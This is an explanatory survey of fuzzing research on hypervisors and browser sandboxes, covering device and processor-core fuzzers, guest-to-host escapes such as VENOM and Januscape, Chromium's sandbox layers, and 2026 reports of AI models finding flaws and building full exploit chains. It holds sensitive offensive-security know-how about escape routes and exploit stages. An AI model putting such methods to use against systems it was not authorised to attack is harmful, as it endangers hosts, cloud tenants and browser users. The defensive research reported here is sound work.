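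MORPHUZZ found all 44 bugs that Nyx had found in the same versions of QEMU and bhyve, and 66 more. It also found five bugs in devices for Arm processors, including a use of freed memory that had been in QEMU for over 13 years. QEMU's developers have adopted the fuzzer, and OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously testing open-source software, runs it on QEMU. This testing had found 81 bugs by the time Bulekov and colleagues published their paper.

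However, it tests each device only in the configurations its operators choose, and one common virtual network card has dozens of options, many of which enable code that otherwise never runs. It also does not measure coverage in devices that run in the host's kernel.

### Learning the order of requests

Devices also expect requests in a certain order. For example, a disk may need the guest to switch it on, then choose a sector, then send data. *MundoFuzz* (Myung, Lee and Lee, 2022) presents a fuzzer that infers such rules from coverage. To do this, it first has to remove the noise that timers and interrupts add to coverage measurements. KCOV avoids this problem in Linux by ignoring interrupts.

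MundoFuzz starts from a recording of a Linux guest using the device. It runs the recorded operations with and without one of them and subtracts the coverage of the shorter run from that of the longer. It repeats this several times and keeps only the code that appears in every result. To find out what a register does, it flips the bits of the value the guest wrote there. If the device then takes a different path through its code, MundoFuzz classifies the register as one that selects functions, and otherwise as one that holds data. Across 16 devices, it classified 87% of registers correctly on average, compared with 33% when it used the raw coverage. Finally, it leaves out whole requests one at a time to find which later requests then behave differently.

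In 24-hour tests, MundoFuzz covered on average 4.9% more branches than a reconstruction of HYPER-CUBE and 6.6% more than Nyx without hand-written descriptions. On the USB controller, it took 20 hours to overtake Nyx with a hand-written description. It did poorly on some network cards, probably because the recordings contained no incoming packets to imitate. It found 40 new bugs in QEMU and bhyve.

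### The record up to 2026

*Hypervisor Testing Research Papers* lists four later fuzzers for virtual devices. ViDeZZo (2023) found 28 new bugs, and VD-Guard (2023) found four. Truman (2025) models each device from the operating-system drivers that control it, and found 54 new bugs in QEMU, VirtualBox, VMware Workstation Pro and Parallels. InSVDF (2025) found two new vulnerabilities in QEMU. The two papers listed for 2026 cover how hypervisors emulate processors and run other hypervisors, not virtual devices. Another recent fuzzer, HYPERPILL, tests closed-source hypervisors.

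Truman's result suggests that device bugs remained after years of fuzzing. But some of its targets had been tested much less than QEMU, and the list does not break down the 54 bugs by hypervisor. It describes complex devices, such as fast NVMe disks and virtual graphics cards, as still underexplored.

### Why the totals do not rank the fuzzers

The bug counts for HYPER-CUBE (54), Nyx (44) and MundoFuzz (40) are not directly comparable. HYPER-CUBE tested six hypervisors, while the other two tested only QEMU and bhyve, after HYPER-CUBE's finds had become public. The teams also used different versions of QEMU, in which developers had fixed old bugs and presumably introduced new ones, and they tested different numbers of devices for different lengths of time. MORPHUZZ and Nyx allow a fairer comparison because they tested the same versions of QEMU and bhyve, although MORPHUZZ tested about twice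 as many QEMU devices.

CVE counts are no better, because they are a poor guide to severity. HYPER-CUBE's 54 bugs received 43 CVEs, while the 61 bugs that Bulekov and colleagues reported in QEMU had received nine. But twelve of HYPER-CUBE's CVEs were for a kind of crash that Red Hat, a major Linux distributor, does not consider a security issue.

According to *Hypervisor Testing Research Papers*, 65% of the papers it surveyed reported CVE counts without severity ratings or without removing duplicates. Its own summary makes a similar mistake by crediting ViDeZZo with 52 new bugs, 24 of which were already known according to the survey's detailed entry.

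### Crashed guests and corrupted hosts

The symptoms of the bugs are more informative than their number. Schumilo and colleagues sorted HYPER-CUBE's finds by symptom and later did the same for Nyx, as did Bulekov and colleagues for MORPHUZZ and Myung and colleagues for MundoFuzz. In this table, memory corruption includes buffer overflows and uses of freed memory:

| Fuzzer | New bugs | Failed assertions and aborts | Memory corruption | Other crashes and hangs |
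|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPER-CUBE | 54 | 26 | 8 | 20 |
| Nyx | 44 | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| MORPHUZZ | 66 | 29 | 14 | 23 |
| MundoFuzz | 40 | 23 | 5 | 12 |

About half of the 204 bugs are failed assertions or similar deliberate stops. An assertion is a check that stops a program when something seems to have happened that its developers considered impossible. In QEMU, the failure ends the virtual machine that caused it, but an attacker who controls that machine could have switched it off anyway.

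The other crashes and hangs also mostly harm the attacker's own guest, although an endless loop can waste processor time that other guests need. But one flaw, which HYPER-CUBE found in bhyve, let a guest crash the host's kernel, which would stop every virtual machine on the computer. That is a failure of isolation even though the attacker gains no control.

About one bug in seven corrupted memory, and these bugs are the most likely to allow an escape. In VirtualBox, for instance, a virtual sound card could clear up to 1,016 bytes beyond the end of a buffer, because its code used the buffer's default size even when the buffer was smaller. Schumilo and colleagues believe an attacker could exploit most of Nyx's memory corruption bugs under the right circumstances, but they did not write exploits to check. The share of dangerous bugs could be higher than one in seven, because some of the plain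 crashes may have worse consequences, as SyzScope found among syzbot's reports.

The best-known escape vulnerability in a virtual device is VENOM, a buffer overflow in QEMU's floppy disk controller that became public in 2015. It let an attacker inside a guest take over the QEMU process and run code outside the virtual machine. Schumilo and colleagues tested HYPER-CUBE on the old version of QEMU, and it found VENOM in an average of 6 seconds when QEMU emulated the processor in software and 50 seconds with KVM. An earlier fuzzer based on AFL had needed an hour and a half. A suitable random test could have exposed the flaw almost at once, but nobody had published one in time. Pan and colleagues list two later escapes, presented at the Black Hat Asia security conference: 3d Red Pill (2020), through a graphics device, and Scavenger (2021), through a storage device.

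An attacker who takes over a virtual device does not always control the whole host. With KVM, the virtual devices run mainly in QEMU, an ordinary process on the host. An attacker who escapes into that process gains its privileges and, according to Henderson and colleagues, the opportunity to attack the host. Careful operators run QEMU under an account with few privileges and behind a system-call filter, so the attacker needs another flaw, usually one in the host's kernel that the filter leaves reachable.

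This second barrier is missing when a device runs in the host's kernel. Linux can move part of a virtual network card there to make it faster, and a flaw in that part may directly give the attacker control of the host. Designers can instead run each device in a separate process with few rights, or leave out most devices, as microVMs do.

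## Fuzzing processor virtualization and closed-source hypervisors

An operator can confine a virtual device to a process with few rights, but the part of a hypervisor that imitates the processor, often called its core, has to run with full hardware privilege. An attacker who takes over the core therefore controls the host and every guest on it. Device fuzzers barely test the core. Ge, Niu and colleagues note in *HyperFuzzer* that all the bugs Nyx found when it tested KVM with QEMU were in QEMU's devices, and none were in KVM's virtual processor.

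### What happens at a VM exit

On an Intel processor, a VM exit (the switch from guest to hypervisor) and its handling take five steps:

1. The processor saves most of the guest's state in a 4 KB control structure, loads the host's state and jumps to the hypervisor.
2. It records the reason for the exit, of which Intel defines 76, and details such as the memory address involved.
3. The hypervisor reads this record. For some exits it also has to fetch the guest's current instruction from memory and decode it.
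4. It performs the operation itself or passes it to a virtual device, then updates the guest's state.
5. It executes a special instruction that resumes the guest.

The third and fourth steps are harder than they look. A guest can access a device's registers with a wide range of instructions, so the hypervisor must emulate most of an x86 processor's more than 800 instructions. Intel's manual for these processors is almost 5,000 pages long. The core also maintains the tables that determine which parts of the host's memory each guest can use.

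*Virtual CPU Validation*, by Amit, Tsafrir and colleagues, describes a small mistake in the hypervisor Xen. A real processor has at most 256 registers of a certain type, but Xen let guests read 1,024. The extra reads ran past the memory page that stood in for the registers, so a malicious guest could crash the host or read other guests' data. Nobody reported an attack, but Amazon rebooted 10% of its virtual machines to install the fix.

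### Intel's processor tests on KVM

A virtual processor should behave exactly like a real one, so in 2015 Amit and colleagues took the tests that Intel uses on its own chips and ran them on KVM. Each test consists of a random starting state, 4,096 random instructions and the correct result, which Intel's software simulator of the processor computes in advance. Any wrong result counts as a failure, which makes the oracle much stronger than that of a fuzzer that looks only for crashes. The tests rely on a generator that encodes what each instruction needs in order to do something interesting, rather than on coverage guidance.

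The project took about a year, including the repairs. The team ran more than 100,000 tests and found 117 bugs, over half of them in the instruction emulator. In 85% of cases, KVM's developers had not followed Intel's specifications. One bug had made some virtual machines freeze about once a month for nearly five years, and developers had failed to track it down on ordinary systems. The team reproduced it with the tests and found the cause within hours.

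Six of the 117 were security flaws. Three let a guest crash the host, two could crash the guest, and one let an ordinary program gain kernel privileges inside the guest. None allowed an escape from the guest. Ordinary programs in the guest could trigger four of the six, because they can also make the hypervisor emulate instructions.

By the end, more than 50,000 tests in KVM's normal mode produced no further failures. That is good evidence that the team had found most of the bugs these tests could find, but a special mode that made KVM emulate as many instructions as possible kept exposing new ones. The team also excluded several features that KVM supported too poorly to test, including nested virtualization (running a hypervisor inside a guest).

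### Solving for the next input

Random instructions rarely meet several unusual conditions at once. One bug in Microsoft's Hyper-V occurred only if the guest was in a rare 16-bit mode, tried to run an instruction from the address range of the interrupt controller, and had a particular instruction at another address. Hyper-V shortened the first address to 16 bits, so it emulated the instruction at the second address instead and crashed.

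Ge and colleagues at Microsoft, Facebook and two universities built HyperFuzzer, which found this bug by working out which inputs would make Hyper-V follow new execution paths. Each input is the complete state of a small guest, including its registers and memory, and can be as short as a few hundred bytes. The guest's first instruction causes a VM exit, and HyperFuzzer stops the test once Hyper-V has handled that exit. Like Nyx, HyperFuzzer uses the processor's tracing feature to record every branch the hypervisor takes.

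HyperFuzzer then replays the recorded instructions, treating the guest's state as a set of unknowns, to work out the condition behind each branch. It reverses one condition and uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations, to find a guest state that would lead execution down the other branch. It also mutates inputs at random, as AFL does.

The recording contains the execution path but no data. HyperFuzzer generates the guest's state, so those values are known, but most of the values in Hyper-V's own memory are not. This matters little, because fewer than 2% of the branches that depend on the guest's state also depend on an unknown value.

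Hidden checks in the processor are more of a problem. Suppose the processor allows a certain exit only if bit 0 of a register is 1, and Hyper-V then tests bit 14. The original input has the value 1, so only bit 0 is set. If the solver's only constraint is that bit 14 is set, it may return 16,384, which clears bit 0, and the processor rejects the input before Hyper-V runs. HyperFuzzer treats each bit as a separate unknown and changes only bit 14, which gives 16,385. Without this technique and a similar one that drops irrelevant conditions, the processor rejected every new input for one of the four interfaces tested.

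As a baseline, Ge and colleagues ran Hyper-V in a software emulator that could observe every value. The emulator took about 0.7 seconds per test, while HyperFuzzer took less than half a millisecond. On each interface, HyperFuzzer still generated at least 96.8% of the new inputs that complete recordings would have produced. In two-hour runs, solving and mutation together covered more code than either alone. Mutation alone ran two to three times as many tests per second but got stuck at difficult conditions, and solving alone covered the least.

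HyperFuzzer found 11 new bugs in Hyper-V, most of them within hours. Ge and colleagues judged that a malicious guest could use six of them to compromise the host. HyperFuzzer is poorly suited to finding races between virtual processors because it handles only one at a time when solving constraints.

### Exits that never happened

Ge and colleagues wrote HyperFuzzer's first inputs by hand, which limited the number of interfaces they could cover. According to *HyperMirage* (Andreas, Specht and Momeu, 2026), earlier fuzzers had tested the handling of only 8 of Intel's 76 exit reasons. The HyperMirage fuzzer needs no handwritten inputs because it never runs the guest during a test. It restores a snapshot of the hypervisor, as Nyx does, and overwrites the registers, control structure and guest memory that the hypervisor is about to read, so the hypervisor handles an exit that the guest never triggered.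 Like HyperFuzzer, HyperMirage combines mutation with constraint solving.

Some of these invented states could never occur on a real machine. In a day of fuzzing Xen, HyperMirage triggered 18 distinct kinds of crash, but 13 were false alarms caused by such impossible states. The team needed about three hours to rule them out.

Letting the fuzzer try odd states also exposed a flaw in Xen. Xen's developers had assumed that when a guest made a hypercall in 32-bit mode, the upper halves of its 64-bit registers would be empty. Intel's manual does not guarantee this, and on every processor the team tested, a guest could leave data there and crash the entire host. Someone writing valid inputs from the manual would probably have made the same assumption.

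Andreas and colleagues compared HyperMirage with HYPERPILL, a fuzzer for closed-source hypervisors, for 24 hours on one processor core. HyperMirage covered 189% more of Xen's virtual processor code and 79% more of KVM's. HYPERPILL is a weak baseline for testing processor virtualization because it mainly targets devices and runs the hypervisor in a slow emulator. It ran 23 tests a second on Xen, while HyperMirage ran 3,357. HyperFuzzer would have been a better comparison, but its code is not public.

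The untested exits also involve less code than their number suggests. Only about 12% of HyperMirage's coverage in Xen and 19% in KVM came from interfaces that earlier fuzzers had ignored. Most of its advantage came from more thorough testing of the interfaces those fuzzers had already covered.

HyperMirage found nine new bugs in Xen and two in KVM. Four were security flaws: two let a guest crash or hang a Xen host, one could crash a KVM host that is set to stop at any kernel warning, and one made KVM leak memory. None is known to allow an escape. The bug counts are weak evidence of which hypervisor is sounder, because Xen's own assertions caught five of its nine bugs. KVM has few such checks, so similar mistakes there could easily go unnoticed.

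### Fuzzing without source code

Outsiders can't add instrumentation to the source code of Hyper-V or Apple's Virtualization Framework. But any hypervisor that uses Intel's virtualization hardware must fill in the same control structure and memory tables. *HYPERPILL* (Bulekov, Liu and colleagues) uses these to identify the hypervisor's inputs.

HYPERPILL first runs the target hypervisor inside a modified version of KVM, with an ordinary guest inside the target. When that guest sends a signal, the modified KVM copies the target's entire memory and processor state, just as the target is about to handle an exit. HYPERPILL then loads this snapshot into Bochs, which emulates an Intel processor instruction by instruction.

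The memory tables show which memory belongs to the guest and which addresses cause an exit. HYPERPILL tries those addresses and all the numbered ports, and keeps the ones that make the hypervisor run distinctive code, which usually means that a virtual device handles them. During fuzzing, it edits the control structure to present one exit after another. Bochs carries out every memory access, so HYPERPILL can detect when a device reads guest memory and supply test data at that moment. MORPHUZZ needed changes to QEMU's source code to do this.

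Hypercalls require a different method, because each hypervisor expects hypercall arguments in different registers. HYPERPILL fills all the registers with random numbers and watches for those numbers in the hypervisor's comparisons. If the number from one register appears, that register probably matters, so HYPERPILL starts to mutate it.

In 24-hour tests on 12 QEMU devices, HYPERPILL covered more code than MORPHUZZ and ViDeZZo on ten, even though both of those fuzzers relied on QEMU's source code. It found 26 new bugs: 11 in QEMU, nine in Hyper-V and six in Apple's framework. Nearly all were in virtual devices, and two were in Hyper-V's hypercall handling. The lower counts for the closed-source products are not evidence that they are safer, because HYPERPILL could use AddressSanitizer only with QEMU. With the others, it had to rely on cruder signs of a bug, such as a forbidden memory access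 or a halted processor.

Fuzzing had already exposed a more serious flaw in Hyper-V. In 2021 Ophir Harpaz of the security company Guardicore and Peleg Hadar of SafeBreach built hAFL1 to test Hyper-V's virtual switch, a driver on the host that handles guests' network traffic. hAFL1 ran on the host and imitated a guest, sending the switch correctly structured messages while the processor's tracing feature measured coverage. The flaw was that the switch would follow a memory address supplied by a guest without checking it.

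Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2021-28476, 9.9 out of 10 for severity. A customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, could have used it to crash a host and all the other customers' virtual machines on it. Running code on the host would have been harder, but Microsoft's security team said it was possible, Harpaz told The Stack's *Critical Hyper-V vulnerability gave RCE in Azure*. According to Akamai, the flaw first appeared in a version from August 2019. Microsoft fixed it about 21 months later, in May 2021. The whole project took two people with an adapted fuzzer only a couple of months.

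### Escapes through KVM's core

Google (2024) set up a reward program called kvmCTF to learn whether anyone could break out of KVM. Participants reserve time on a real host, log in to a guest and attack the host from there.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape | $250,000 |
| Write to any host memory | $100,000 |
| Read any host memory | $50,000 |
| Limited write to host memory | $50,000 |
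| Crash of the host | $20,000 |
| Limited read of host memory | $10,000 |

Two years later, Hyunwoo Kim, who had also published Dirty Frag, won the top prize. Kim disclosed three escapes through KVM's core in the summer of 2026. Each of these on its own gives an attacker who controls a guest's kernel full control of the host.

In June, Kim disclosed the first publicly known escape from KVM on Arm processors (*ITScape*, 2026), stressing that it was "not one of the commonly disclosed QEMU escapes". In July, Kim disclosed a flaw affecting both Intel and AMD processors and reported that it had already been exploited successfully in kvmCTF (*Januscape*, 2026). Google paid $250,000 for it, according to TagTeam's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*. The August flaw, Zapscape, is in the same part of KVM as Januscape (The Hacker News, *New Zapscape KVM Flaw Could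 Let*, 2026). According to a comment in Red Hat's bug tracker (2026), Kim demonstrated Zapscape on an emulated machine and did not consider it a ready-made attack on a cloud.

Januscape and Zapscape threaten hosts that offer nested virtualization to untrusted guests. Modern processors translate a guest's memory addresses in two stages, first through the guest's own tables and then through the hypervisor's. A guest inside a guest would need a third stage. KVM therefore combines several sets of tables into one shadow table and must keep it correct when any original changes. In Januscape, KVM reused a piece of a shadow table for a purpose it didn't fit, and as a result used memory it had already freed. The fix added one condition to one line, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*.

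The flaw had been in Linux for about 16 years, so Amit's team and the HyperMirage team probably both tested versions of KVM that contained it, but neither was likely to find it. Amit's team had excluded nested virtualization. HyperMirage resets the hypervisor after every exit, and Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves nested virtualization poorly explored, because many of its exits make sense only after earlier ones.

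Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* tells operators who can't update at once to switch off nested virtualization, which requires stopping every virtual machine on the host first. Amit and colleagues had recommended in 2015 that hypervisors disable every optional feature by default. That default would have protected many hosts from guests using Januscape or Zapscape, though apparently not from ITScape. Some Linux distributions let any local user start virtual machines, and Kim warned that such a user could exploit Januscape to take over the machine.

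### Is the core sounder than the devices?

Fuzzers have found far fewer bugs in hypervisor cores than in virtual devices. The last row of this table combines the totals for HYPER-CUBE, Nyx, MORPHUZZ and MundoFuzz.

| Method | Code tested | New bugs | Most serious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's tests | KVM's core | 117 | 6 security flaws |
| HyperFuzzer | Hyper-V's core | 11 | 6 security flaws |
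| HyperMirage | Cores of Xen and KVM | 11 | 4 security flaws |
| HYPERPILL | Mostly devices | 26 | not rated |
| Four device fuzzers | Mostly devices | 204 | 29 memory corruptions |

The only method that found many bugs in a core, 117 in total, was also the only one that could detect incorrect results. The other fuzzers would have missed most of those bugs because the runs would have appeared normal. The low counts for HyperFuzzer and HyperMirage therefore partly reflect what they could detect.

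The amount of code also plays a part. QEMU's hundreds of thousands of lines of device code imitate many devices, while the core imitates one very complicated processor. The core is also harder to test, since reaching its deeper code took constraint solving, hardware tracing and control over the guest's entire state.

It is less clear whether fewer people have tested the core. Andreas and colleagues write that researchers have examined the core much less than device interfaces. But in STAR Labs' *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025), a contest team recalls choosing device code over nested virtualization partly because it believed the software's own maintainers had fuzzed device code less than the core. The team also expected more attacker-controlled input per line of device code. Its escape used a double fetch, the type of bug that MORPHUZZ has trouble replaying.

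In the summer of 2026, one person published three escapes through KVM's core in about two months, one of them through code that had been there since around 2010. This is the best evidence that few had been found before because few people were looking. Finding three so quickly would be very surprising if the core were nearly free of serious flaws.

Device code also continues to produce escapes. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a team used an integer overflow to escape VirtualBox and won $40,000, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day One Results*. Cyera's *Escaping the Guest* describes how language models specially trained by the company found another VirtualBox escape, through a virtual graphics device. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Anthropic's Claude found a QEMU escape after a handful of prompts.

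A bug that looks like it can only cause a crash can be enough to escape a hypervisor. In *From virtio-snd 0-day to hypervisor escape*, Mišetić turned an overflow in QEMU's virtual sound device into a reliable escape, even though the attacker could not choose the bytes written.

The core's record shows that its flaws are harder to find, but not that it is sounder. Its flaws are also more serious. An attacker who escapes through a confined QEMU device still needs a second flaw, in the host's kernel, although OpenAI's run of October 2026 suggests that such flaws are now easier to find. An attacker using ITScape, Januscape or Zapscape would not need a second flaw.

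## Fuzzing browser sandboxes

With Januscape, an attacker needs only one flaw to get from a guest to the whole host. Browser designers try to prevent any single flaw from giving an attacker that much access. Anyone can publish a web page, and a visitor's browser runs its scripts without asking, so designers expect hostile code and assume that some of it will get through the first defenses.

### Four layers in Chromium

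Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome and Microsoft's Edge. To get out of the browser, a hostile page usually has to cross four layers:

1. The JavaScript engine. Chromium's engine, V8, turns a page's scripts into machine code that should touch only the scripts' own data. The attacker needs a flaw that lets a script read and write other memory.
2. The V8 sandbox. It confines such a script to one region of the process's memory, so the attacker needs another flaw to reach the rest.
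3. The renderer process. The attacker can now run any machine code, but only in the browser's restricted child process, which Chromium calls a renderer. Each renderer normally handles pages from a single site, which keeps data from other sites out of reach.
4. The browser process or the kernel. To leave the renderer, the attacker needs a flaw in the parent process (called the browser process), in another privileged process or in the operating system.

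An attacker who escapes through the browser process has the user's rights, but typically also needs a kernel flaw to control the whole machine. An attacker who exploits a flaw elsewhere in the renderer, such as in the text layout code, can bypass the second layer, the V8 sandbox, because it only limits the damage from flaws in V8.

The V8 sandbox changes how V8 stores references. An ordinary pointer can hold any address in the process, so an attacker who overwrites one can aim it anywhere. V8 instead reserves a terabyte of address space (2⁴⁰ bytes) for the scripts' data and stores each reference as a 40-bit distance from the start of that region, so any value an attacker writes there still leads to a location inside it. For objects outside the region, V8 stores a position in a table that scripts cannot overwrite, so an attacker who changes the position can only select another entry. When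 Google declared the sandbox ready for wider testing in spring 2024, it put the slowdown at about 1%.

### Assuming the renderer will fall

The renderer, written mostly in C++, processes untrusted scripts, images, fonts and video. Google reported in 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer. V8 accounted for 60% of those flaws. A safer programming language would still leave many of these V8 flaws, because they are errors in the logic V8 uses to generate machine code. Designers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually control the renderer.

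Firefox has the same basic design, with each site running in its own sandboxed content process under a privileged parent. It also uses a technique called RLBox to confine some third-party libraries within a process. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that "no layer is bulletproof" and describes how attackers combine flaws in the rendering code and the sandbox.

People also test the sandbox under this assumption. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, an AI model searching for sandbox escapes is allowed to change Firefox's source code, as long as the altered code runs only in the content process. The altered process simulates one that an attacker has taken over. Mozilla's reward program has similar rules, so a researcher can report a flaw in the sandbox without first finding one in the renderer.

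### Generating JavaScript

Randomly changing bytes in a script nearly always produces a syntax error, so the engine rejects the script before running it. To avoid this, Fuzzilli, Google's fuzzer for JavaScript engines, makes its changes in a simpler internal language and translates each result into JavaScript. Every operation in that language lists the earlier values it uses, so Fuzzilli can replace one value with another and still have a valid program, much as syzkaller passes a file handle from one call to the next. Fuzzilli also uses coverage guidance.

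The hardest part of a JavaScript engine to test is the compiler that speeds up frequently used functions. After a function has run many times, the compiler produces faster machine code based on the kinds of values seen so far, omitting checks that appear unnecessary. If an omitted check was needed in some rare case, the code may treat a number as a memory address. To expose the mistake, a generated program must run the function often enough to trigger compilation and then supply the rare case. Even then, the program may return a wrong answer without crashing, so some fuzzers run each program with and without these optimizations and compare the results.

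Some flaws remain beyond the reach of fuzzing. Mozilla describes one in Firefox's handling of tables that fuzzers had missed for years. Triggering it took a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit counter. A fuzzer that builds tables row by row, with a 99.9% chance of adding another row each time, would reach 65,536 rows about once in 3 × 10²⁸ attempts. Coverage guidance would hardly help, because the browser runs the same code for row 60,000 as for row 1,000.

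Google runs its browser fuzzers on a service called ClusterFuzz, which does for Chrome roughly what syzbot does for Linux. When Google open-sourced ClusterFuzz in February 2019, it was running on more than 25,000 cores and had found over 16,000 bugs in Chrome. By February 2023, Google had counted about 27,000 bugs in its own software, including Chrome. These totals include many bugs an attacker could not use, and they do not separate bugs inside the renderer from bugs that would let an attacker escape it.

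### Corrupting memory on purpose

V8's developers fuzz its sandbox using a test version of the engine in which scripts can overwrite any memory inside the sandboxed region. The fuzzer corrupts the scripts' data at random and lets V8 continue. An ordinary fuzzer would have to find a flaw in V8 before it could test the sandbox, which would be far too slow.

V8 crashes often under this treatment, and most of the crashes are harmless. The oracle has to ignore damage within the region, which the fuzzer itself caused, and report only accesses outside it. In a typical flaw, V8 reads a length from the region and uses it unchecked when copying data elsewhere. Virtual devices that read guest memory have similar flaws.

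### Fuzzing messages between processes

A renderer requests services from the browser process through Mojo, the message system involved in the 2025 attack on Chrome. Developers define each Mojo interface in a file that lists its messages and the type of every field. Chromium needs these files to generate its own code, so they already contain much of the information that syzkaller's developers have to write by hand. The fuzzer acts as a hostile renderer and sends sequences of correctly structured messages with unexpected values or in an unexpected order. Someone still has to write code that puts the browser process into a realistic state first.

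For Firefox, Mozilla adapted Nyx, the snapshot fuzzer first built for hypervisors, to restore the whole browser before each test.

Mozilla calls sandbox escapes "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing". Many depend on races between processes, and others involve no error that a sanitizer would report. In one case, a compromised content process could send the parent process any image as desktop wallpaper, and the parent would decode it. Every message was valid and nothing crashed, but any flaw in the image decoder, normally confined to the content process, would take effect in the parent. A tester would have to ask which process should handle untrusted images to notice this.

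### Renderer flaws and sandbox escapes

Totals for browser bugs rarely distinguish flaws in the renderer from flaws that cross the sandbox. Mozilla published 12 of the reports behind its fixes of spring 2026 in enough detail to sort them:

| What the flaw affects | Reports |
|---|---|
| Only the content process | 6 |
| The parent, from a compromised content process | 4 |
| The parent, through a malicious network server | 1 |
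| The barrier around a third-party library | 1 |

Mozilla calls its selection somewhat arbitrary and wanted to include a range of subsystems, so the true share of sandbox escapes is probably not a third. One of the four, the wallpaper flaw, would have been useless without a second flaw in the image decoder.

Attackers have also had to combine flaws, and did so before the 2025 attack on Chrome. In August 2024 Microsoft reported that North Korean attackers had combined a V8 flaw with one in the Windows kernel. Two months later the security company ESET caught a group called RomCom combining a Firefox flaw with one in a Windows service. In both 2024 attacks, the attackers escaped the sandbox through a flaw in Windows, which the browser's developers could not fix.

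Bug bounties and contest prizes suggest that escaping the sandbox is harder than running code inside it. Under the reward scheme Google announced in August 2024, a researcher could earn up to $55,000 for running code in a renderer and up to $250,000 for running it in an unsandboxed process. At the 2024 Pwn2Own contest, one contestant earned $100,000 for a Firefox exploit that included a sandbox escape. A year later, two entries that stayed inside Firefox's sandbox earned $50,000 each.

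Bounties for typical engine flaws are far below these maximum rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test set of 183 flaws in the engines of Chrome and Firefox, in which the V8 flaws alone had public bounties worth $1.5 million. Dividing that sum by all 183 flaws gives about $8,200, so the average for the V8 flaws, which were only some of the 183, is somewhat higher. Bounties are only a rough measure of difficulty, because they also reflect how much harm a flaw could do, and a company may raise them to attract researchers to a neglected area.

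### AI searches of Firefox in 2026

Mozilla had tried language models on its code for several years, but early ones raised too many false alarms. That changed in early 2026, when Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox for two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it had fixed in all of 2025. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bug reports from Opus 4.6, all of them describing real bugs. The model could test suspected bugs with AddressSanitizer before reporting them.

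Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing machines. Each agent searched one file, wrote a test to trigger any flaw it suspected, and ran the test. Using an early version of Mythos Preview, the system found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April 2026. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The high-severity count is about two and a half times the high-severity total for 2025.

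Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, and over 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla gives a rough split of their origins:

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
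| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

AI models therefore found at least four-fifths of the bugs. This comparison understates how useful fuzzing is, because developers had already spent years fixing the bugs that fuzzers found. Some of the remaining bugs were old, including a 20-year-old flaw in Firefox's code for transforming documents.

Mozilla generally gives a flaw a high rating when AddressSanitizer reports a dangerous kind of error that a web page can trigger. It assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the flaw and does not usually build an exploit to check, so a high rating does not mean that anyone has exploited the flaw. Mozilla also points out that most single flaws, even highly rated ones, are not enough to compromise Firefox.

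In April, Mozilla wrote that "defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. It argued that attackers have long benefited from flaws that took months of skilled human work to find, and that they lose this advantage once machines can find the same flaws cheaply. But in November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may have entered the code after April, but seven months of intensive AI searching had not found every flaw.

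### From flaws to complete chains

After finding flaws in a browser, an attacker still has to exploit several of them and combine the exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to do this was Anthropic's greatest concern about the model and one of the main reasons for restricting access to it.

In one test, Anthropic gave models crashes from Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed, and asked them to write exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The models had only 50 kinds of crash to work from, so many of the 181 exploits must have relied on the same flaws. The engine ran without Firefox's process sandbox, so the result measures only the first step of an attack.

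The V8 sandbox held out against AI models for a little longer. ExploitBench, a test built on 41 patched V8 flaws, awards points for each stage from triggering a flaw to running code of the attacker's choice. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Mythos Preview Surpasses SCONE-bench Results in Smart Contract Exploitation* quotes Anthropic's finding that every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the V8 sandbox. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench.

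OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on them than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and exploited two previously unknown V8 flaws.

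Several models went on to cross every layer:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Unnamed browser | Four flaws combined to escape both the renderer's and the operating system's sandbox |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened browsers | Promising flaws and partial exploits, but no complete chain |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Unnamed hardened browser | Commands run on the host when the browser opened a file |
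| October | A public OpenAI model, used by the company XBOW | Chrome on Windows | Three flaws combined to run code on Windows |
| October | Claude | Chrome | Escape from the sandbox |

In another case, Carlini and colleagues combined a browser exploit with a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation, so that a visit to a web page let the attacker write to the operating system's kernel. Mythos Preview found and exploited the initial browser flaws by itself, but Anthropic's researchers worked with it on the later steps. They also used it to extend a browser exploit so that one site could read another's data, such as a bank's. An attacker who can do that may not need to leave the browser.

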